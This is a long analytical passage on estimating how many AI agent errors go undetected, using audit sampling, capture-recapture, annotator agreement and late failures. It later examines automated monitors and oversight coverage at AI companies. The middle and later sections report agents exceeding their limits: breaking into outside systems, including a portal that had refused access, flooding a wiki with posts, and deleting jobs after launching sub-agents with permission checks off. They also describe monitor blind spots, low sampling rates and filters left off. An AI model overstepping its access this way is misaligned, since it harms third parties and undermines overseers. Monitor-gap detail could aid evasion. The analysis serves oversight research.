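A plain random sample consists mostly of routine work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one of them lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 items of each kind gives a much steadier detection rate, but an analyst has to reweight the results before drawing conclusions about ordinary work.

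To reweight a sample, count each error as one divided by the chance that the audit would pick that item:

$$\hat M = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{errors found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose 200 of the 2,400 unreviewed payments went to new suppliers or to accounts that had recently changed. The accountant checks half of these risky payments and one in 20 of the other 2,200, or 210 in all. She finds four errors among the risky payments and one among the routine ones. The raw error rate is 5 in 210, or 2.4%. After reweighting, each error in a risky payment counts as two and the one in a routine payment counts as 20, so the estimate is 28 errors in 2,400 payments, or 1.2%.

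The single routine error accounts for most of that estimate. If she had found two, the estimate would have been 48, and if she had found none, it would have been eight. Favouring risky work is a good way to find expensive errors, but it can make the overall error rate less certain. Reweighting also requires every payment to have some chance of selection.

### Patients who never get the definitive test

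Many companies recheck only work that someone has already flagged. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. For example, doctors screen for prostate cancer with a blood test for a protein called PSA. They recommend a biopsy, the definitive test, only if the level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this leaves little information about whether men below the threshold have cancer.

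A medical test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, corresponds to an overseer's catch rate for errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that giving a definitive test only to people who test positive makes sensitivity look too high, because the ill people whom the first test missed are never counted. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this problem, called verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

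Suppose an overseer flags 50 of 1,000 payments, and an accountant checks those 50 and finds that 40 are wrong. The overseer flagged every error that anyone knows about, so his catch rate appears to be 100%. The accountant then checks 50 of the other 950 at random and finds three errors. At that rate, the overseer missed an estimated 57 errors among the 950, and his estimated catch rate falls to 40 out of 97, or 41%.

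The standard medical correction, by Begg and Greenes, uses the same reasoning. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how the method uses the proportion of ill people among those who had the definitive test to estimate how many of the others are ill. Like the corrections for bail data, it can fail if doctors chose whom to test for reasons missing from the record, such as a patient looking unwell. A random audit avoids this problem because chance determines which cases are checked.

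The PSA paper's simulations showed that the correction is unreliable when the checked sample contains few missed cases. If the accountant had found one error in her 50 payments instead of three, the estimated catch rate would have been 68%, and if she had found none, it would have been 100%. She would have to check several hundred unflagged payments to get a stable figure.

Checking flagged and unflagged cases by different methods is also misleading. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels, and researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard. An accountant who phones the supplier about every flagged payment but only glances at the unflagged ones will find fewer of the overseer's misses than one who phones about both.

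### Two independent reviewers

In the second design, two people check the same work without seeing each other's results, and the manager compares their lists. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If he also found half of all the errors, his 15 imply a total of 30. In general,

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}} = \frac{20\times 15}{10} = 30$$

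where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and n₁₂ is the number both found. Together they found 25 different errors, so an estimated five remain.

Biologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many animals in the next catch have marks. Mills's formula for planted faults is a version of capture-recapture, which software engineers have applied to inspections since the early 1990s. The method needs a record of which errors each reviewer found, because the two totals alone don't show how many errors both reviewers found.

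The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other reviewer finds it. Real errors differ in difficulty, which makes the estimate too low. For example, there might be 20 easy errors that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding and 20 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds 20 on average, and about 16.4 of these appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives about 24 errors instead of 40. Together the reviewers find about 23.6, so the manager would think they had missed about one error when they had missed about 16.

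Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) measured the problem in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. Professional inspectors at a NASA centre read eight versions of requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers compared the estimates with the true numbers for every possible pair of inspectors. The formula above typically gave an estimate 45% too low. If the estimate of 30 were off by that much, the true number would be about 55, and the reviewers would have missed 30 errors instead of five.

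Briand and colleagues judged that none of the estimators they tried was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the better estimators were those that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others. Multiplying the estimates from two inspectors by a fixed factor didn't make them reliable, because the size of the error varied between documents. The worst underestimates stayed well below the true number of defects, while the milder ones became overestimates.

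The method can still help someone decide whether to check again. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and found that a version of the formula designed for small samples led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. For the example above, this version, due to Chapman, gives

$$\frac{(20+1)(15+1)}{10+1}-1\approx 29.5$$

which is almost the same answer. The manager can treat a large estimate of remaining errors as a reason for another review, but she should not treat a small one as permission to stop.

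Estimates can also be too high. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) used requirements documents from a university course and found that estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after two.

Shared difficulty is also a problem when the reviewers are AI models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviews by models from two developers found 56 and 64 of them, with 35 in common. Capture-recapture would put the total at about 102, roughly a third too low. Song could not verify all of the session records, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also found overlap. It compared six systems that look for planted errors in astrophysics papers and found correlations of 0.2 to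 0.54 between the sets of errors they detected.

Adding more AI reviewers gives less information than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21}\approx 3.5$$

Choosing the most accurate models may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their errors when they were more accurate or came from the same developer.

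### Varying the amount of review

The third design adds careful review to randomly chosen hours of the agent's work and compares the number of justified interventions in those hours with the number in ordinary hours. As with randomly assigned overseers, a large difference is unlikely to come from harder tasks in one group of hours. Suppose the extra review raises the catch rate to 90% in half of the 1,000 hours.

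| Expected interventions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary hours | 8 | 8 |
| 500 hours with added review | 9 | 180 |

With added review, interventions rise by about 12% for Agent A, which is too little to notice with these numbers, and more than twentyfold for Agent B. The manager could see Agent B's increase in far fewer than 1,000 hours. Agent B would have about seven interventions after 20 hours with added review, and probably none after 20 hours without it.

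A sharp rise is informative even if she doesn't know how good the added review is. The ratio of the two intervention rates equals the ratio of the two catch rates, and no catch rate can exceed 100%, so Agent B's ordinary catch rate is at most about 8/180, or 4.4%, allowing for chance variation.

She can conclude little from the absence of a rise unless she knows that the added review works. If the second reviewer only glances at Agent B's work and raises the catch rate from 4% to 4.5%, interventions will rise by 12.5%, just as they do for Agent A. She could distinguish the two cases by planting errors in the hours with added review, because reviewers would catch 90% of them for Agent A and fewer than 5% for Agent B.

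Long tasks can make the added review look more productive than it is, because someone may notice an error from an ordinary hour during the next, more carefully reviewed one. The company can avoid this by randomly selecting whole tasks instead of hours. For the invoice agent, it would select individual payments. Because that agent's overseer now reviews nothing, every justified correction would reveal an error that would currently go uncorrected.

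### Who decides what counts as an error?

All three designs assume that careful people will agree on what an error is. Modgil (2026) tested a similar assumption in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*. Three trained annotators independently read the same record of 56 actions by a coding agent fixing a bug in astronomy software. Using the same written instructions, they marked where someone should have made the agent pause, reconsider or explain what was unclear.

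The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Six actions had flags from two annotators, and none had flags from all three. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.047. One pair of annotators had fair agreement, another had slight agreement, and the third pair agreed less than chance would predict.

The share of actions needing intervention therefore depends on the rule for combining the judgements. It is 41% if one annotator's flag is enough, 11% if two have to agree, and zero if all three do. The share of problems an overseer catches also depends on which annotator is the auditor. If the annotator with six flags were the overseer, they would have caught three of the eight problems (38%) flagged by one of the other annotators, but none of the 15 flagged by the third.

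Capture-recapture fails here too. The first two annotators shared three flags, which gives an estimate of 8 × 6 / 3, or 16 problems. The first and third also shared three, which gives an estimate of 40. The second and third shared none, so the formula divides by zero. The annotators may have overlapped so little because they had different ideas of what they were looking for, whereas a small overlap normally suggests that many errors remain.

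The study covers one record of one agent, and the agent did eventually fix the bug. One annotator had to start again after flagging 53 of the 56 actions, apparently because the task wasn't clear. The annotators were also judging when to step in, which is harder to agree on than whether a finished result is wrong. The study is a good reason to test agreement before relying on an audit, but it doesn't show how well people would agree on other work.

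Other studies found much better agreement on narrower questions. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, gave three annotators explicit definitions and asked whether each step an agent took on a computer served the user's request. Agreement was 0.84 on a similar scale, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers had selected or constructed many of the records to contain deviations, and 44% of the steps were off-task. Borderline cases may be more common in ordinary work.

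The same reviewers can agree often on one question and much less on another. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators gave identical scores for an agent's helpfulness 49.6% of the time and for the risk of its tool use 91.5% of the time. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether it had misused a tool. The last figure may be less impressive if misuse was rare, because two people who each flag 1% of cases at random will agree 98% of the time. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a human reviewer and an AI judge agreed reasonably well on whether agents had gone beyond their task, but only slightly on logical errors.

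A company should therefore write down what counts as an error before the audit and have two people judge some of the same items separately. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used a similar procedure to judge agents' actions. Its annotators discussed the definitions before three people labelled each item. The three agreed on 165 items, split two to one on 67, and all chose different labels for 11. Other reviewers settled the unresolved cases, but the researchers kept the individual labels, so readers can still see where people disagreed.

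The manager can judge many payments on facts alone. If two accountants disagree about whether an account belongs to the supplier, they can phone the supplier and ask. But they may never agree on whether the agent should have queried an unusually large bill before paying it, so the manager should count such cases separately and give the error rate as a range, with and without them.

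## What do failures found later reveal?

A company has to choose to run an audit, but some errors surface without one, when a supplier complains, a customer demands a refund, or a program crashes and its developers undo the latest change. If an agent's error caused such a failure, the overseer missed that error at the time.

Complaints could distinguish the two agents that had 16 interventions each. In 1,000 hours, Agent A's overseer misses about four errors and Agent B's misses about 384. If one missed error in ten leads to a complaint within three months, the company can expect 0.4 complaints about Agent A and 38 about Agent B. Even if only one in a hundred does, the company can expect about four complaints about Agent B and probably none about Agent A. The comparison fails if Agent B mostly makes errors that nobody outside the company would notice.

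### Cancers found between screenings

Cancer screening programmes use later diagnoses to find out what they missed. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women for breast cancer and finds 60 cases. Over the next two years, doctors diagnose another 20 among the women with clear results, often because a woman notices a lump. The interval cancer rate is then 2 per 1,000 women screened, and the estimated share of cancers that screening caught is

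$$\frac{S}{S+I} = \frac{60}{60+20} = 75\%$$

where S is the number found at screening and I the number of interval cancers. On the day of the screening, the same calculation would have given 100%.

Some of the 20 tumours may have been too small to see at the screening, or may not have existed yet, so radiologists re-examine the earlier images. If they can see the tumour in five of the 20, the original readers missed five of 65 visible cancers, or about 8%. The other 15 are a reason to screen more often or with a better machine, but not to blame the readers. Hindsight can distort this check, because a faint mark is easier to spot when you know where the tumour turned up. The count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that readers miss at one screening and find at the next.

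The invoice manager could copy two features of this method by counting each late complaint against the month of the payment, not the month the complaint arrived, and by following every month's payments for the same length of time. Otherwise a busy new month will look good simply because suppliers haven't had time to complain. With 90 days of follow-up, she can compare March with April fairly, but she has to wait until the end of July for April's figure.

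Her own record is only nine days long. Suppose every wrong payment eventually brings a complaint, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of τ days. If the agent spreads its payments evenly over T days and she then waits another w days, the share of errors she will have heard about is

$$h = 1-\frac{\tau}{T}\left(1-e^{-T/\tau}\right)e^{-w/\tau}$$

If complaints take 30 days on average, she will have heard about only 14% of the errors by the end of the ninth day. If none of the 3,000 payments has drawn a complaint by then, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.7%. After another 60 days without a complaint, the limit falls to 0.11%, or to 0.23% if half of the suppliers would never complain. None of these limits is close to the one in 3,200 (about 0.03%) she needs before she can stop reviewing the larger payments, but waiting two months requires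 almost nothing of her.

### Break-ins that AI companies found late

In 2026, three AI companies confirmed that their agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. All the cases in the table happened while the companies or their contractors were testing or training models.

| Case | Happened | Discovered | Made public | First to notice | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
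| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face during the attack, by OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face | 9 days for OpenAI to make the link |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | OpenAI | 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the Australian government |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Before 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Unclear |
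| Anthropic, fourth case | January | After the first review | By 9 September | Anthropic | About 6 to 8 months |
| Google's Gemini, three organisations | May | By late July | September | Probably the contractor, Irregular | At most about 3 months |

Detection delay is the time between an error and its discovery by someone able to act on it, so it can differ between the parties. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the July attack long before OpenAI did. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, then disclosed it without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of that disclosure to ask about the attack. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only on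 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about its own investigation.

OpenAI's monitoring had raised alarms before the attack. OpenAI's August technical report says a security tool flagged unusual activity in its research network on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

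In the weeks before the attack, people looked, recognised that something was wrong and acted on part of it, but they didn't grasp how serious it was. If OpenAI had stopped the tests at the first alert, it would have done so 14 days before the attack began. The company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, including automated review, so that the tests would show what the models could do. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well OpenAI supervises agents in ordinary use.

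Outsiders have examined only a small part of this period. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the events of 7 to 13 July. Readers can learn a lot about that week from their 91-page analysis, but it was not meant to establish what else happened in May or June. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will see records of flagged behaviour and interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

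### What the quiet periods showed

The Medicare breach went unnoticed for much longer, 54 days. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had refused the agent access, but the government's systems failed to detect the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why. OpenAI found the breach in a review of old agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack.

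OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for reporting security flaws, and the agency running the portal took five more days to alert Australia's cyber-security authority. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might not have been discovered without that email.

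The silence before August was still some evidence, though weak, that nothing terrible had happened, because a breach that brought down the portal would probably have drawn attention sooner. Later details fit this. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But the silence was no evidence that the agent had stayed within its limits, because it would have been just as complete if the agent had copied the same files every day.

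Companies can discover failures faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, according to Kwon, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this had let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. One case can't show how often the alarm works, and a company is more likely to learn of the incidents its alarm catches than of those it misses.

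Raftari's chronology of the cases at Anthropic and Google is based partly on press reports. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It missed a fourth, from January, because the review had left out some sessions, and found it only when it examined those. Until then, the January test seemed free of incidents because nobody had reviewed it. Anthropic has since described automated checks that block suspicious actions and alert people while a test is running.

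Google's case was discovered differently. Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, tested Gemini in May and says it notified Google in late July. OpenAI says that Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar problem in a test of OpenAI's models, which suggests that Irregular was checking its past work. Google said that Gemini had stopped in all three instances, though only after gaining access. Google reportedly didn't disclose the incidents publicly at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. The public record doesn't show what monitoring was running in May, so the delay could mean that an alarm failed or that there was none.

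### Why a handful of cases gives no rate

Nobody can work out from these cases how often agents break into systems. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. The two numbers probably measure different things, since one incident can affect several organisations and a notification doesn't prove serious harm.

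Most of these notifications came after OpenAI had started looking for incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. A chart of known incidents by date of discovery would therefore rise sharply in the late summer of 2026 even if the agents had behaved no worse than in the spring. Calculating an error rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of comparable runs, and for most of these incidents nobody outside the companies knows that number.

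Anthropic's first review is the exception, with three incidents in 141,006 sessions, or about one in 47,000. But this rate comes from security tests, in which the company asks its models to attack things and removes their usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how an agent that pays invoices would behave. The rate also depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise an incident, and the sessions they left out turned out to contain another one.

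The same caution applies when a search finds no failures. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach like OpenAI's of Australian government websites. That is far better evidence than not having looked. How much better depends on what share of such breaches the search would have found, which Anthropic could estimate by planting some in the transcripts.

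### Twice as many code changes, and no more reversals

Most late failures are less dramatic than a break-in. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main code. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

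Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold between early 2025 and April 2026 while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. On these figures, the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered much of the gap, checking 84% of pull requests, up from 19%.

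The usual signs of trouble changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

One reading is that code quality did not decline. He and colleagues reason that if lax review had let more bad code through, developers would have had to undo or repair more of it afterwards. They also checked whether developers opened a bug fix within a week of merging AI-written code. Developers did so more often than after merging other code, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier overall. The two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points, well within what chance would produce.

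The other reading is that a revert, like an intervention, depends on someone noticing a problem. A developer then has to trace the problem to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 changes contain a serious defect and developers revert half of those, so the revert rate is 2%. Later, 160 of 2,000 changes contain one and developers revert a quarter of those. The revert rate is still 2%, although the share of defective changes has doubled from 4% to 8%.

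This second reading requires two changes that happen to cancel out, which is less likely for defects that everyone notices. If a defect stops customers from logging in, they will complain however carefully anyone reviewed the code. The reading is more plausible for quiet defects, such as a report that leaves out refunds, because a reviewer might have been the only person who would ever compare that code with what it was supposed to do.

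Growth in the number of pull requests can also lower the revert share by itself. That number rose by roughly 9% a month. If developers took three months on average to revert a bad change, April's share would be the reverts of January's mistakes divided by April's larger number of pull requests, which would make it about a fifth lower. If most reverts happen within days, as seems likely, the effect is small.

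However, the study's model estimated that at the usage levels of April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. That would raise their share from about 14% to 20%. The extra fixes could be for faulty new code or for old bugs that developers finally had time to address. Without access to the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell which. AI tools also write more consistent titles than people do, which makes their fixes easier to count.

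The data make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, which is all He and colleagues claim. They say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that they can't rule out a decline in quality. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because it reflects reviewers' decisions and the review process had changed. The company could learn more by tracing each known defect to the change that caused it and when that change was made, or by having engineers recheck random samples of merged code from before and after the mandate.

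### Failures that come late or never surface

Failures can surface too late to help evaluate the agent in use. A company that replaces its agent's model every three months may receive most of the complaints about one model after it has switched to the next. The old model's record then provides little evidence about the new agent, although it can still show how well the overseer was checking.

Measured delays are also too short on average, because they come only from failures already found. Suppose an agent makes errors at a steady rate for 100 days, and each takes 200 days on average to surface, again with an exponential distribution. By day 100, only 21% have surfaced, after an average delay of 31 days. A manager who used 31 days as the true average would calculate that about 70% of the errors were already known. The delays of up to eight months in the table of break-ins have the same bias.

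The cause of a failure may be unclear as well. Australian officials initially worried that OpenAI's agents had also breached three other government bodies, but the deputy prime minister later said those interactions appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. At the invoice company, a duplicate payment could be the agent's fault, or the supplier could have sent the same bill twice under different numbers. The accountant needs a record of what the agent saw and did before she counts the payment against the agent.

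The worst gap is unreported failures. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Moderators were deleting the pages in June. According to Fortune (2026), the posts stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, and researchers infer that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. The public heard nothing until outside researchers published a report in September, more than two months after the deletions began. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

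The researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages because the wiki kept its edit history. A 40-dollar overpayment to a supplier who doesn't report it leaves a trace only in the company's accounts and the supplier's, so the manager will never hear of it unless someone compares the two.

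## Do automated monitors settle the question?

An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that checks an agent's actions and blocks or flags some of them. It could compare those two sets of accounts every night, or check each payment before the money leaves the bank. A company with a good monitor might go weeks without a human intervention and still stop most of its agent's errors, so a long interval between interventions doesn't necessarily mean the agent is unwatched.

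The manager then has to interpret the monitor's record instead of the overseer's. Suppose the monitor raises four alarms in 1,000 payments, all of them justified. The agent may have made five errors, of which the monitor caught 80%, or 100 errors, of which it caught 4%. In general, the share of actions that set off an alarm is

$$a = q\,d + (1-q)\,f$$

where q is the share of actions that contain a consequential error, d the share of those errors that the monitor catches, and f the share of good actions that it flags by mistake. The equation for interventions has the same form, and few alarms can again mean a small q or a small d.

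A monitor is much easier to test than a person, though. The manager could run thousands of old payments with known errors through a copy of it overnight, without fatigue affecting the results.

### What auto mode's classifier caught and missed

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, which is an AI model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block", replaces many of the approvals that users would otherwise give. It works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first one flagged, and lets most of it through. Anthropic published these test results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model:

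| Test set | Where the cases came from | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code | Blocked 8.5% | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Sessions where an employee refused the action, or where it was flagged afterwards | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Generated for the test, many of them disguised | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

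An overreaching action goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

The 0.4% is 40 flagged actions in 10,000. Anthropic counts them all as false alarms, so the figure measures how rarely auto mode interferes with ordinary work. It doesn't show how many bad actions got through, because Anthropic describes no separate check of the other 9,960. If all 40 were false alarms, there may have been no bad actions. If all 40 were justified and the classifier missed 17% of bad actions, there were about 48 bad actions, and the classifier allowed about eight.

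The number of alarms also depends heavily on the settings. With the first stage alone, the same 10,000 actions would have produced 850 blocks instead of 40, and the classifier would have missed fewer overreaching actions. A manager who saw alarms fall by 95% after an engineer added the second stage might wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

The 17% miss rate matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier, but it is based on only about nine misses, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The true rate is probably higher, because the sample leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier receives, and a system usually does somewhat better on cases its developers have already worked with.

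The data-theft result is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic invented the attempts, so the result supports a claim only about the kinds of theft the company thought to generate. None of the three sets provides much evidence about payments to wrong accounts.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. An invoice agent told to settle everything outstanding with a supplier might pay a bill that the company is disputing, and a monitor could classify the instruction as permission.

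Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, such as file contents, because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. A payment monitor built this way would have the same problem with account numbers, and an invented account number is the error the manager most needs it to catch.

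Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. The 93% approval rate doesn't show how many users review actions that carefully, so we can't say whether the classifier misses more than a typical user does.

### How much of their own agents' work AI companies see

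AI companies use monitors on the agents that work inside the companies, where the volume is far beyond what people could read. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November report from Apollo Research, estimate that less than 0.01% of this activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The estimate combines the companies' statements with Apollo's own inferences:

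| | What Apollo cites from the company | What Apollo infers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 a week. | There are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people review 0.00005% to 0.0001% of them. |
| OpenAI | A March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents | Between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' coding trajectories were escalated for review. |

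A transcript, or trajectory, is the record of an agent's run. The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same number. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so Apollo estimated it by dividing the weekly flags by the share of transcripts flagged. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Apollo inferred the percentages for OpenAI from OpenAI's account, so they deserve less confidence.

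These figures count only safety review. An engineer who asks an agent for code may read every line without adding to the 50. People may therefore still read some of the other 99.9999% of the work, though they may not be looking for the same problems as a safety reviewer.

People at Anthropic review about one flagged transcript in 2,000. That could be enough, because software first removes probable false alarms and summarises the remaining transcripts for the reviewers. If 100,000 flagged transcripts include 40 real problems and the software forwards them all, the reviewers see every one. But they would also see 40 if there were 4,000 real problems and the software forwarded only 1% of them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human-review steps, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

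How the company picks the transcripts matters more than what share people read. If reviewers could recognise every problem and found none in 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts, they could conclude that the problem rate is probably below about 0.1%, even though they had read only 0.003% of 100 million transcripts. The 50 transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week can't support such a conclusion, because software picks them for looking suspicious.

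### Work that never reaches the monitor

A monitor can't flag work it doesn't receive. Anthropic's risk report covers February to July 2026, and ai.rud.is lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the company's monitors checked:

| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Output with written-out reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Output with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
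| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The first two kinds went to a monitor that received only the model's output, and the other three went to a monitor that also received the prompt.

The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for the risk of misaligned models all happened in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is. If the company samples each request independently, the chance that a monitor receives at least one of an incident's n requests is

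$$1 - 0.998^{\,n}$$

The chance of an incident appearing in ten requests is 2%. It would take about 350 requests to have an even chance of seeing one, and the monitor would still have to recognise it.

In another case from the risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its after-the-fact monitoring didn't cover it. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a record. Until the deletion, these agents had raised no alarms, so a count of alarms would not have distinguished them from perfectly behaved agents.

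In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic says it has since expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Some internal use is therefore still not covered, and a sampled category can count as covered even if the monitor receives only one request in 500.

A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the filters on contractors' chats with Claude and the logging of flags from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later had a Claude model review what people had typed in those chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and ai.rud.is reports that the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 that didn't come from safety testing.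 The eleven months without a recorded flag were not evidence that the chats were safe, because flags weren't being logged. The contractors were chatting with a model, not running agents, but a manager who sees no flags from an agent's monitor also needs to know whether the monitor was on and logging.

### When the monitor shares the agent's blind spots

Even a monitor that receives everything can miss the errors that matter if it tends to fail on the same cases as the agent. In a 1980s experiment on such shared failures, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently from one specification and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

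Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had coding agents write 48 programs from the original specification and ran them on a million random inputs. Ghanem adds that the researchers tried hard to make the programs different, using five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. The programs still shared many failures, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

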